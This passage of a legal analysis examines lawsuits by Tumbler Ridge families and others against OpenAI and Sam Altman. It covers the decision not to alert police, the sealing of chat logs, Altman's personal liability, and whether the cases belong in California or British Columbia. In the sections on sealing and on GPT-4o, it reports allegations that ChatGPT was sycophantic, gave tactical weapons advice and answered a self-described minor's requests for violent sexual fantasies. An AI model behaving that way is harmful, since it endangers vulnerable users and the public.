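OpenAI says it weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy and the harm a needless police visit can do. There is some evidence that people inside the company did argue about this. Wells's later *Journal* article, *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, described staff who worried that OpenAI was not reporting plans for violence. According to Inshorts, employees at one meeting pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. This is a second-hand version of the newspaper's account, but it places the resistance in the legal department, which reports to Kwon, rather than in Lehane's department.

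In June 2025, OpenAI was also making privacy arguments in a copyright case unrelated to violence. The news organisations suing it wanted it to keep users' chat logs. Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein ordered OpenAI that month to continue preserving them despite its objections. When a magistrate judge later told it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99 per cent of them were irrelevant to the copyright claims.

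OpenAI's concern for privacy therefore predates the shooting. But the comparison is limited, because privacy was also a convenient reason to withhold evidence from an opponent in the copyright case. The argument for privacy was also stronger there, since it protected millions of people whom nobody suspected rather than one user whose messages had frightened trained reviewers.

US federal law may have contributed to OpenAI's caution. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain providers can disclose users' messages, but makes an exception for telling an American government agency about an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's "imminent" threshold looks similar to that exception. A cautious lawyer might have hesitated to send a Canadian's chats to Canadian police if the emergency was doubtful. But OpenAI has not said publicly that this was its reasoning, and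 it could have sought advice from the FBI.

Some of OpenAI's critics share the privacy concern. An article in The Tyee (2026), a British Columbia news site, accused the company of offering police referrals to avoid regulation. It also warned that vulnerable people may stop telling chatbots about their distress if a company can report them under criteria the public can't see, though it said nobody had studied this effect on people seeking help. OpenAI was therefore weighing a possible harm of unknown size against a possible shooting, and reasonable people could have misjudged that without trying to hide anything.

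On the public evidence, concern about publicity may have influenced OpenAI's decision, but the claim that it kept quiet to save itself from ruin is weak. Concern about publicity can also coexist with sincere concern for privacy, since a lawyer who believes in privacy may be more easily persuaded by a privacy argument when it also suits the company.

### The unfair-competition count

California's unfair competition law prohibits business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent", and any one of the three is enough. The concealment allegations sound like fraud, but the fraud provision is a poor fit for the families' case. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs who sue over a deception must have relied on it. Nothing OpenAI had said about ChatGPT's safety led the children at Tumbler Ridge to go to school that day.

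"Unfair" is a better fit. Courts disagree about the test. Some weigh the harm a practice does against the business's reasons for it, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy found in existing law. Under the first approach, motive would matter a great deal, because sparing innocent users a police visit is a much better reason for withholding warnings than protecting a valuation.

Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property because of the practice, a condition California voters added in 2004. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), customers met this condition by showing they had bought locks falsely labelled as made in America. The families bought nothing from OpenAI. They could point to funeral and medical bills, but a judge may regard those as personal injury costs, which other laws already cover.

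The families mainly want a court order from this count. According to Legal Newsline, they are asking the court to make OpenAI stop users it has removed for violence from returning, refer dangerous users to the police, and stop ChatGPT from favouring agreeable replies over public safety in high-risk conversations. Federal courts also require plaintiffs seeking such orders to show that they are likely to be harmed again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not obtain an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. OpenAI can argue that the families are no more likely than anyone else to suffer another attack by a ChatGPT user. This argument is probably the most serious threat to the count, and it does not depend on whether OpenAI concealed anything.

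### The fight over the chat logs

McIntyre reported that in November 2026 OpenAI was also trying to keep thousands of messages between the shooter and ChatGPT sealed. The plaintiffs wanted most of them public. Under *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), a party in the Ninth Circuit generally needs compelling reasons to seal documents attached to an important motion, and embarrassment or the prospect of more lawsuits is not enough.

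Judge Corley rejected the request on December 3. According to CP24, she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, and she called its reference to British Columbia's privacy law "vague". In more than a month, nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She also thought a blanket seal was particularly inappropriate when the press had already published many of the messages.

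The plaintiffs themselves wanted to black out possible sexual content involving a minor and tactical advice about weapons and explosives, even though the tactical advice may well be the material most damaging to OpenAI. Corley agreed to black out the tactical advice but not the sexual content, because one of the main issues is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor, including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

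The sealing request is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought in June 2025. Almost any company facing 41 lawsuits would try to keep such messages out of the newspapers, and OpenAI could also worry that releasing one user's chats would undermine its privacy arguments in other cases. Its conduct after the attack was mixed. On February 11, it did not tell provincial officials about the first account, but the next day it asked them to put it in touch with the RCMP, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*. The request came about a week before the *Journal*'s story.

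Privacy is a less convincing explanation for a separate dispute in Canada, because a regulator's confidential investigation threatens users' privacy much less than publication does. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and that in October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI was thus citing British Columbia's privacy law in San Francisco while resisting the official who enforces it. These positions may be compatible, since a company can respect a law and still dispute the extent of a regulator's powers.

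## Why is Sam Altman a defendant in person?

Altman was OpenAI's chief executive when it launched GPT-4o and when it decided not to call the police about the shooter. Under California law, a company's officers are not personally liable for its wrongs just because of their position. The families have to prove that Altman himself took part in a wrong, directed it or approved it.

### The rule for officers

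The leading case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), also concerned a crime by an outsider. Frances T. lived in a Los Angeles condominium complex where there had been a run of burglaries, including one in her home. She asked for better outdoor lighting and, when she got none, put up her own. The board of the owners' association ordered her to take it down. She cut the power to comply, and that night an intruder attacked and robbed her.

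The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors individually. It held that directors and officers can be liable if they authorise, direct or take part in the harmful conduct, or if they carelessly fail to act on a danger under their control that they knew or should have known about. In either case, the plaintiff must show that an ordinarily prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

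Approving wrongdoing can count as taking part in it. In *PMC, Inc. v. Kadisha* (2000), a company sued investors who had taken over a rival business. The company's former employees had set up that business, allegedly with stolen trade secrets. The investors had not taken the secrets themselves, but a state appeal court held that they could still be liable if they knew or had reason to know of the wrongdoing and let it continue.

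So Altman could be liable if he knew what the reviewers had recommended and let the refusal stand, even if he never ordered his staff to keep quiet. But the directors in *Frances T.* had dealt with the plaintiff's lighting themselves, while nothing public shows that Altman had heard of the shooter before February 2026. He also cannot be liable for approving a decision that was not wrongful, and if OpenAI had no duty to call the police, Altman almost certainly had none either.

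### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The families allege that Altman rushed the launch to that date over the objections of safety staff. In an unrelated case over a user whose mental state was deteriorating, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) similarly alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of safety testing into one week.

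The repetition adds little evidence, because the suits seem to draw on the same journalism. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The plaintiffs say that Altman did this personally, whereas the newspaper referred to "leaders". Their claim is a reasonable guess about a chief executive and a major product, but they will need documents or witnesses to prove it.

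A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI designed the hurried tests to find out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. They were not designed to measure whether GPT-4o would encourage a troubled teenager over hundreds of messages. Another month of the same tests might well have missed the behaviour the families complain about.

GPT-4o also launched 13 months before OpenAI's software flagged the first account, and the company had updated the model several times by then. If Altman had given the testers until autumn 2024, GPT-4o would presumably still have been ChatGPT's default model in June 2025. The families would have to show that more testing would have changed the design, not just the launch date.

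They can point to a warning Altman received that week. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", which Tech Justice Law calls hollow. The exchange shows that Altman knew of the criticism, but Leike was criticising the company's priorities in general and did not identify a defect in GPT-4o.

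Altman's post of April 27, 2025 is probably better evidence. He wrote that recent updates had made GPT-4o's personality too sycophantic and that OpenAI was working on fixes. He therefore knew about the problem weeks before the first account was flagged, which fits the part of *Frances T.* about known dangers. But OpenAI began withdrawing the latest update the next day, so Altman can argue that he acted. The families would need to show he knew that GPT-4o was still too sycophantic without that update.

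The plaintiffs would also have to base this claim on negligence. Strict liability applies to the businesses that make and sell a product, and Altman can argue that OpenAI, rather than he personally, made and sold this one.

### Who overruled the reviewers?

The allegation about June 2025 is simpler. If Altman saw the reviewers' recommendation and rejected it, he took part in the decision, though the families would still have to prove duty and causation.

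The plaintiffs do not seem to know who made the decision. In paragraph 30 of the M.G. complaint, they blame Altman by name, but in paragraph 65 they say that the leaders who made the decision are not yet known. Federal rules allow plaintiffs to plead alternative and even inconsistent versions of events, and outsiders rarely know who said what in a company's meetings. But OpenAI's lawyers can fairly ask how the plaintiffs know that Altman overruled anyone if they can't say who made the decision.

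A judge might therefore treat the claim about Altman as a conclusion, which the court does not have to assume is true. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a man detained by the US government after the September 11 attacks sued the attorney general and the director of the FBI. He alleged that they had personally approved harsh conditions for him and other detainees because of their religion, race and national origin. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he had not alleged enough facts to make this plausible. The families have more facts to support their claim, since the question reportedly reached OpenAI's leaders, and Altman is the most senior of them.

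Later filings name individuals but differ on who made the decision. The plaintiffs in the September suits say that either Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, or someone under him made it and that Altman "ratified" it. British Columbia, which sued on September 21, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, but the newspaper's February article attributed the decision to the company's leaders as a group.

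Overruling a recommendation means making the decision, while ratifying a decision means accepting one that someone else has already made, which requires knowing about it. The timing also matters, because if Altman first heard about the shooter after the attack and then defended his staff, his approval could not have contributed to the deaths.

The plaintiffs allege that Altman and OpenAI's other leaders understood what staying quiet would mean for the people of Tumbler Ridge, in a passage quoted in MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). They need to prove that kind of knowledge, but the allegation is rhetoric until they can support it with evidence such as a message or a meeting. It also implies that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about Tumbler Ridge in particular in June 2025, which is doubtful unless the shooter had named the town.

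OpenAI's denials do not clarify Altman's role. Jason Kwon, the executive who oversees the investigators, complained to Bond of false claims about "individuals who were not involved in the process". He gave Lehane as "just one example" and did not say whether Altman was another. Kwon also said that his investigators and lawyers work on the standards for referrals. If so, a hard case would naturally have gone to Kwon, who is not a defendant, before it went to Altman.

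### The letter to Tumbler Ridge

Altman wrote his letter of April 24, 2026 after speaking with the town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby. He wrote that they had agreed a public apology was necessary, but that the community also needed time to grieve. The letter appeared about two months after the *Journal*'s article and five days before the April suits.

In it, Altman apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the police to the account it had banned. This confirmed the ban and the failure to alert the police, which Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's policy chief, had already disclosed to the Canadian government in February. Altman did not write that employees had urged OpenAI to call the police, that he had played any part in the decision, or that a call would have prevented the attack. He used "I" in the apology ("I am deeply sorry") and "we" for the failure ("we did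 not alert law enforcement"), but a chief executive would write it that way whether or not he had known at the time.

Eby called the apology necessary but far from sufficient. Cia Edmonds, Maya Gebala's mother, called it "soulless" and replied, "We do not accept it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Parents sue OpenAI over Canadian school shooting by transgender suspect* (2026). She wrote as if for the whole town, though other residents may have felt differently. Some of the anger was about how the families had learned of the chats. In another of the April suits, Lance Younge and Jennifer Geary, who lost their 12-year-old daughter, say they found out from the *Journal*, not from OpenAI.

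The families call the letter an admission by a party. In evidence law, such a statement need not confess to anything. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that its contents are true. But under the federal rules, a party cannot object to its own statements as hearsay. The families can use the letter against Altman because he wrote it, and against OpenAI because he wrote it as chief executive. They could have used it against OpenAI even if they had not sued him.

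Altman's letter of apology is almost no evidence that OpenAI had a legal duty to protect the people at the school, because that is a question of law for the judge. The letter is more relevant to breach, because jurors may think that a company that regrets its silence knows it should have called. OpenAI would answer that Altman was writing with hindsight, ten weeks after eight people had died.

The letter would help the families much less in a Canadian court. Under British Columbia's Apology Act, passed in 2006, an apology is not an admission of fault, and courts cannot consider it when deciding fault, even if the person apologising accepts blame. California's narrower rule protects expressions of sympathy but not statements of fault. The US federal rules of evidence have no general protection for apologies.

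### What naming Altman gains the families

Suing Altman makes it easier to question him under oath, although the families could have sought his testimony as OpenAI's chief executive anyway. Judges often shield senior executives from questioning unless they have first-hand knowledge that nobody else can supply. Altman will find it harder to get that protection because he is accused of making the decision himself. As a party, he must also answer written questions and hand over relevant documents that he controls, which could include messages on his phone.

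Naming Altman also gives him personal reasons to want the lawsuits settled, because bereaved parents are accusing him by name, whereas a company can treat a lawsuit as a business cost. Other plaintiffs have sued him too. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, names Altman and five OpenAI companies as defendants.

The families probably don't need Altman's money for ordinary damages, because OpenAI is far richer than he is and companies usually cover such costs for officers who were doing their jobs. But Altman could face a large punitive award of his own. A jury sets punitive damages separately for each defendant, taking that defendant's wealth into account, and California does not let defendants insure themselves against them.

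California does not generally allow punitive damages in wrongful-death claims, a rule the court applied in *Tarasoff*, the case about the therapist's duty. Most of the April plaintiffs are relatives of the dead and would need to seek punitive damages through the estates' survival claims, but Maya Gebala can seek them directly.

OpenAI could owe punitive damages even if Altman were not a defendant, because the plaintiffs could prove that a senior executive they have not sued acted with malice.

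### Altman's defence

So far, Altman has relied on the same defences as OpenAI, set out in their joint motion of November 18, as McIntyre reported. Published accounts of the motion mention no separate argument that he played no part in the decision.

That silence is not a concession. If OpenAI wins on duty, the negligence claim against Altman over the call that was never made should fail too. Simply denying the allegations would also help him little at this stage, because the judge has to assume that properly pleaded facts are true. He could argue that the plaintiffs have not pleaded enough facts about him, and paragraph 65 would be his strongest support.

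If the cases get as far as hearing evidence, Altman's simplest defence would be that nobody told him about the account. That would also help OpenAI, because it would remove the most obvious senior person from the argument for punitive damages. Their interests could conflict if Altman said that he had been involved but that his staff had played down the danger, because he would be blaming people whose conduct OpenAI has to defend.

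He could also argue that the decision was reasonable. The M.G. plaintiffs allege that the leaders who overruled the reviewers argued that the risk was not "imminent", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Families of Tumbler Ridge Shooting Victims Sue OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). If so, their reason came from OpenAI's referral threshold. A chief executive who followed that threshold on his lawyers' advice would have a good argument that he met the prudent-person test in *Frances T.* The argument would be much weaker if he had read the chats or knew that trained reviewers thought real people were in danger.

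On the public evidence, the claim about June 2025 is the more serious of the two against Altman, because the launch was so far removed from the attack. The judge could dismiss him and keep OpenAI in the case, but the families could ask to bring him back if OpenAI's emails showed that he had made or approved the June 2025 decision. California generally allows two years to sue over an injury or death, which would give them until February 2028. Injured children usually have longer.

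## Why are Canadian families suing in California?

The main reason is money, according to the families' Canadian lawyer, John Rice. He told Mach (2026), in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, that what his clients could recover in British Columbia is "massively dwarfed" by what they could recover in California. OpenAI says the cases belong in British Columbia, where the shooting happened. If Judge Corley agrees, she can dismiss them on that ground alone.

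### How a US court has power over the case

Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases, and these claims rest mostly on state law, so the families need section 1332(a)(2) of title 28 of the US Code. It lets a federal court hear a dispute between citizens of a US state and citizens of a foreign country if more than $75,000 is at stake. Altman lives in California. A corporation is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated, which for OpenAI is Delaware, and the state where it has its headquarters.

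OpenAI OpCo could complicate federal jurisdiction because it is a limited liability company, which legally has the citizenship of all its owners. If any owner were foreign, there would be foreigners on both sides of the case, which section 1332(a)(2) does not cover. This would not be a problem if other American companies in the group own all of OpCo, as seems likely.

An American citizen who has settled in Canada also can't use this route, because for this purpose they count as a citizen of neither an American state nor a foreign country. Such a plaintiff would have to sue in a California state court. Each family filed its own suit in April, so one American plaintiff would not prevent the other families from using this route.

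The court's power over the defendants is a simpler question. Under *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a plaintiff can sue a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, no matter where in the world the events took place.

### The suit the Gebala family dropped

On March 9, 2026, a month after the attack, Maya Gebala, her mother and her sister sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass killing, according to The Canadian Press' *Mother of wounded Maya Gebala sues OpenAI over mass shooting* (2026). They also alleged ChatGPT had described earlier acts of violence to the shooter as precedents. Mach reported that they called the chatbot a "pseudo-therapist" and accused OpenAI of releasing it without enough safety testing.

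Much of the later American complaint was therefore already in the Canadian one. The family withdrew the Canadian complaint and joined the other families in San Francisco on April 29. Rice argued that a Canadian court could not deter a company of OpenAI's size, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. CKPG Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Jay Edelson, the families' American lawyer, said OpenAI had tried to slow down earlier cases and that suing where the witnesses are would speed this one up.

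OpenAI can point out that the family's lawyers once thought a court in British Columbia was good enough. That is fair but not very damaging, since lawyers often file at home first and look at other options later. Withdrawing a claim in British Columbia does not generally prevent a plaintiff from bringing it again, so the family could return there if the American court decides the case belongs in Canada.

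### What each law would pay

British Columbia's *Family Compensation Act* (1996) lets the spouse, parents and children of a dead person sue whoever wrongfully caused the death. The Act counts grandparents and step-parents as parents, but brothers and sisters have no claim. It provides for damages "proportioned to the injury resulting from the death", and courts have long read "injury" to mean financial loss. Relatives can also recover any funeral costs and medical bills they paid for the dead person.

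In British Columbia, bereaved families generally get nothing for grief or for the lost company of the person who died. Most other provinces allow something for this, according to 2021 briefing notes that the B.C. Ministry of Attorney General (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. The ministry's comparison of Canadian wrongful-death laws also shows no punitive damages in any of them.

The ministry addressed those notes to David Eby, now premier, who was then attorney general and had said publicly that he wanted to reform the Act. Officials estimated that compensation for grief would cost between C$100 million and C$300 million, much of it paid by the province and its public car insurer, and recommended commissioning a study. In 2024 Mike Bernier, who then represented Tumbler Ridge in the provincial legislature, proposed a private member's bill to allow compensation for grief and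 lost companionship. The bill did not become law, and in June 2026 the campaign group In Their Name was still complaining that nothing had changed.

The families told the court on November 5 that British Columbia's rules could leave some of them with little more than funeral costs, McIntyre reported. Mark Stacey could probably claim more, because his wife had a job and he lost her income and household help. Even parents can sometimes recover more than funeral costs. After a vehicle hit and killed 17-year-old Eric Shim, his parents persuaded a judge that he would have given them about a fifth of his future income, according to iNFOnews' *BC court cites Korean filial tradition in payout to parents*. The province's appeal court has also recognised the value of cheap labour a child would have provided to a family business, as Law360 Canada's *B.C. Court of Appeal increases damages award to parents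 who lost son* explains.

But those parents had evidence of what a son would have done for them. Parents of a 12-year-old would have to guess at the child's career, income and generosity decades ahead, and a judge could reasonably award nothing.

California lets parents claim for the loss of a child's love, companionship and care. It does not compensate them for grief itself, though jurors may find the distinction hard to apply. Christopher Robinette, a law professor in Los Angeles, told CKPG Today that California caps wrongful-death awards only in medical malpractice cases.

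Suppose that OpenAI is liable for the death of a 12-year-old who had no dependants, that the funeral cost $15,000, and that a California jury values the lost companionship at $5 million. The figures are invented, and the example ignores exchange rates.

| Loss | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Funeral | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Money the child would have given the parents | Little or nothing without evidence | Little or nothing without evidence |
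| The child's love and companionship | Nothing | $5 million |
| Punitive damages | None | None in the parents' own claim, but perhaps some through the child's estate |

OpenAI might not have to pay all of the $5 million, because a California jury can divide the fault. If the jury assigned 10 per cent of it to OpenAI, the company would owe $500,000 for lost companionship and up to the full $15,000 for the funeral. That is still more than thirty times what the parents would get in British Columbia.

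In British Columbia, a dead person's estate can sue for some financial losses but not for the person's suffering or future earnings, so the estate of a child who died at the scene can claim little. The families' Canadian lawyers slightly overstated this when they said that the murdered children's estates cannot sue OpenAI for damages there. In California, an estate can probably claim punitive damages only if the child lived for at least a short time after being shot.

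### Maya Gebala's injuries

The difference is smaller for Maya Gebala. Canada limits damages for pain and suffering because of *Andrews v. Grand & Toy* (1978), a case about a young man who lost the use of his arms and legs in a collision with a company's truck. The Supreme Court of Canada set a ceiling of C$100,000, partly because it did not want awards to climb as they had in the United States. Rice told Mach that inflation had raised the ceiling to roughly C$475,000 by July 2026.

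This ceiling does not apply to the cost of care or lost earnings, and the court in *Andrews* treated proper care as the first priority. A child with a permanent brain injury could claim both care costs and lost earnings under either law, and the sums are likely to be very large.

British Columbia's law is also better for plaintiffs in one way that Rice didn't mention to Mach. When the injured person is blameless, each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss, including pain and suffering. If a court put 10 per cent of the fault on OpenAI, Maya could collect the full C$475,000 from it. In California, OpenAI would owe only 10 per cent of the damages for her pain and suffering, so a jury would have to set them above C$4.75 million for her to collect more. A jury might well do that for injuries as serious as hers, but she has less to gain from suing in California than one might expect from the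 headline figures.

The largest difference for her is in punitive damages. Rice says the highest punitive award in a Canadian civil case is C$1.5 million, and that even ten times as much would mean little to OpenAI. His figure seems to leave out a Quebec class action against three tobacco companies, where a judge awarded about C$131 million in punitive damages in 2015. Quebec has its own legal system and that case involved a huge number of smokers, so it doesn't show what one child in British Columbia would get, but it weakens the claim that Canadian courts cannot punish a large company.

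Punitive damages are limited in California too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that the limit may be closer to one to one when compensation is already substantial. Even at nine to one, a punitive award of a billion dollars would require about $111 million in compensation. If Edelson asked a jury for a billion dollars and got it, a judge could still cut the award heavily.

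### When a US court sends a case abroad

Forum non conveniens allows a judge to dismiss a case the court has the power to hear. Freshfields, an international law firm, describes a two-step test in which the defendant has the burden of proof. OpenAI must first show that a court in British Columbia is available and adequate. It must then show that the convenience of the parties and the public interest favour that court strongly enough to override the families' choice.

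The leading case is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981). A small plane crashed in Scotland in 1976, killing six Scots. A representative of the passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and admitted choosing to sue there because American law was more favourable. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. It held that judges should give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court, because they can't assume that a foreigner chose it for convenience. It also held that less favourable law abroad should ordinarily get little weight, unless the remedy there is so inadequate that it is no remedy at all.

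This is bad for the families, because Rice has said publicly that they came to California for the damages. They would have to argue that a claim for funeral costs amounts to no remedy, but other courts have accepted very poor remedies. In *Gonzalez v. Chrysler* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that a Mexican father should sue in Mexico over the air bag that had killed his three-year-old son, though the most he could recover there for the death was about $2,500. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Corley, treated New Zealand as an adequate alternative for the victims of a plane crash even though they could not sue for damages there and had to rely on a public compensation scheme.

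British Columbia will therefore almost certainly count as adequate, provided that OpenAI agrees to be sued there. That agreement would be worth having in writing, because OpenAI has resisted being sued in Canada before. When Canadian news publishers sued it for copyright infringement in Ontario, OpenAI argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it or, failing that, that Ontario was the wrong place for the case (Sookman, 2025). The judge let the claims against six OpenAI companies go ahead, according to *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)* by Lenczner Slaght, the publishers' law firm.

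OpenAI has argued in Canada that an American court would be better, and in California that a Canadian court would be better. These positions are not strictly inconsistent, because a dispute over how a company trained its software is very different from one over a shooting. Still, they give Corley a good reason to attach conditions to any dismissal. American judges often require a defendant to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction, give up any defence that the new suit was filed too late, and make its witnesses available.

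### Where are the witnesses?

OpenAI asked Corley on September 2 to send the cases to Canada. According to MLex, OpenAI argued that the police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are in British Columbia and can't be subpoenaed from California. The families replied on November 5 that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was based in California.

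Both descriptions are probably accurate, and which witnesses matter more depends on what the trial is about. Evidence about the review, the decision not to call the police and the design of GPT-4o is in California, while evidence about whether a call would have prevented the attack is mostly in British Columbia, including the records of what police did about the guns in the shooter's home. OpenAI's forum argument is therefore strongest on causation and less convincing on the duty to warn, an issue the company says it can win without evidence from anyone.

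Either court could get evidence from witnesses in the other country. An American judge can ask a Canadian court to order someone to testify, and Canadian judges usually agree, though the process is slow and often produces a recording instead of a live witness. American law also lets people involved in a foreign lawsuit ask a US court to order someone in its district to give evidence. OpenAI can promise to send current employees to British Columbia, but not former ones. If either of the two reviewers who allegedly wanted to call the police has resigned, the families will much prefer a court in San Francisco that can order that person to appear before a jury.

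A better argument for OpenAI is that it may want to blame others who cannot be brought into the American case. In British Columbia, it could ask the court to make the RCMP or a health authority share the cost of a judgment. It probably couldn't do that in San Francisco, because US law gives foreign governments broad immunity. The Supreme Court gave weight to the same problem in *Piper*, where the manufacturers could not bring in the pilot's estate or the company that ran the plane. The problem matters somewhat less here because a California jury can assign part of the fault to those who are not in the case.

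### Whose case is it?

The public interests include each place's stake in the dispute, the burden on its courts and jurors, and how familiar the judge is with the law that applies. OpenAI argues that the cases concern British Columbia's policing, mental-health care, gun rules and schools. According to Weichel, the company wrote that the province's interest in these matters "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state".

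California's interest in the case is more than "generalized". The families say that people in California read the shooter's messages, argued about them and chose not to make a phone call. The state has an obvious interest in whether a company based there behaves carelessly, even when the victims are abroad.

OpenAI's argument that British Columbia needs to decide these questions at home also became harder to make when the province itself sued in California, as Weichel reported in September. British Columbia has now asked the same court to decide some of those questions, though a government can want its own courts to examine its institutions while seeking larger damages elsewhere.

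Recent precedents support both sides. In *Pavlovich v. Gaiman*, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a woman's lawsuit against the writer Neil Gaiman, filed in Wisconsin, where he had moved. She alleged that he had sexually assaulted her in New Zealand, which he denies. Suing a defendant in their home state therefore does not guarantee that the case will stay there. The families' case differs, however, because they allege wrongdoing in San Francisco rather than abroad.

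The Ninth Circuit has generally been more reluctant to dismiss cases that could be heard abroad. In *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000), young Dominican baseball players sued the San Francisco Giants over abuse by one of the team's scouts in the Dominican Republic. A San Francisco judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it, noting that a foreign plaintiff's choice of court still deserves some deference, though less than a domestic plaintiff's. In *Lizarraga v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2025), a divided panel also revived a suit by journalists based in El Salvador over spyware on their iPhones. That decision is unpublished and does not bind Corley.

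The lawsuits are slightly more likely than not to stay in California, because the defendants are based there and made the disputed decisions there. But Corley could well rule the other way, because British Columbia has reliable courts that work in English and judges have wide discretion over this question.

Moving the cases to Canada would also deprive OpenAI of what may be its strongest defence to the claims about ChatGPT's replies, because neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 binds Canadian courts. In return, it would face much lower damages. OpenAI asked to move anyway, which suggests that it takes the prospect of a Californian jury very seriously.

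A dismissal could easily end the families' cases in practice. The law professor David Robertson found in a 1987 survey that hardly any of the injury cases American courts had dismissed on this ground reached trial abroad. Some of those plaintiffs would have faced courts much less accessible than British Columbia's. But a family whose claim is worth little more than the cost of a funeral may decide against years of litigation, particularly since the loser of a civil case in British Columbia usually has to pay part of the winner's legal costs.

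By early December 2026, the press had reported neither a ruling on OpenAI's request nor a hearing date. The families' lawyers told Global News in April that they expected jury trials in 2027, which now looks optimistic.

### A Californian court could still apply Canadian law

Keeping the cases in San Francisco would not guarantee the families damages under California law. A California judge can apply British Columbia's *Family Compensation Act* instead, with help from experts on Canadian law if necessary.

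Which country's law applies can affect which country's courts hear the case. In *Pavlovich*, the appeals court treated New Zealand's interest in applying its own law as a reason to dismiss the case in favour of New Zealand's courts, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Upholds Dismissal of TVPRA Claims Against Neil Gaiman*. If Corley thinks Canadian law governs most of the dispute, she may be more willing to let Canadian judges apply it.

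A federal court hearing claims under state law uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. In California, the judge asks whether the two places' laws differ on the point in dispute, and whether each place has a genuine interest in applying its own. If both do, the judge applies the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. The judge does this separately for each issue, so one law could govern OpenAI's duty and another the damages.

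The families' best precedent is *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). A Mexican man died in a car crash in California, and his widow and children, who lived in Mexico, sued the Californian drivers. Mexican law would have limited their damages to about $2,000. The California Supreme Court applied California law instead. It reasoned that such limits exist to protect defendants from large awards, and that Mexico had no defendants to protect in this case and no interest in preventing its own residents from recovering more.

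The families can say the same about British Columbia, and the ministry's briefing notes support them. The province and its car insurer are almost always the defendants in wrongful-death cases, and officials were worried about what reform would cost them, not about saving OpenAI money.

Unlike the shooting, however, the crash in *Hurtado* happened in California. OpenAI can rely on *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), in which a man said he had breathed in asbestos from a boiler in Oklahoma decades before he fell ill in California. The California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma time limit that defeated his claim, even though the boiler's maker was not an Oklahoma company. It reasoned that a state may want to limit the liability of any business operating within its borders. British Columbia could have the same interest in companies that offer services there, such as OpenAI. But unlike OpenAI,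 the maker in *McCann* was not headquartered in California, and the families are complaining about decisions made there.

The choice of law also affects what the families must prove. Canada's common-law provinces do not recognise strict liability for defective products, so under British Columbia's law the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless in designing ChatGPT. Californian law seems more natural for judging what a company did in San Francisco, and the families have a respectable argument, based on *Hurtado*, for Californian damages too.

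The families would be unlikely to get the same result from a court in British Columbia. Since *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994), Canadian courts have generally applied the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and they would probably find that this wrong occurred where the victims were shot. If Corley sends the cases to British Columbia, Canadian limits on damages will almost certainly apply. If she keeps them, the families will still have to win the argument over damages.

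## Who else has sued, and where do the cases stand?

Futurism reported that the families' lawyers described the seven suits filed in April as the first of dozens. By November 19, OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting.

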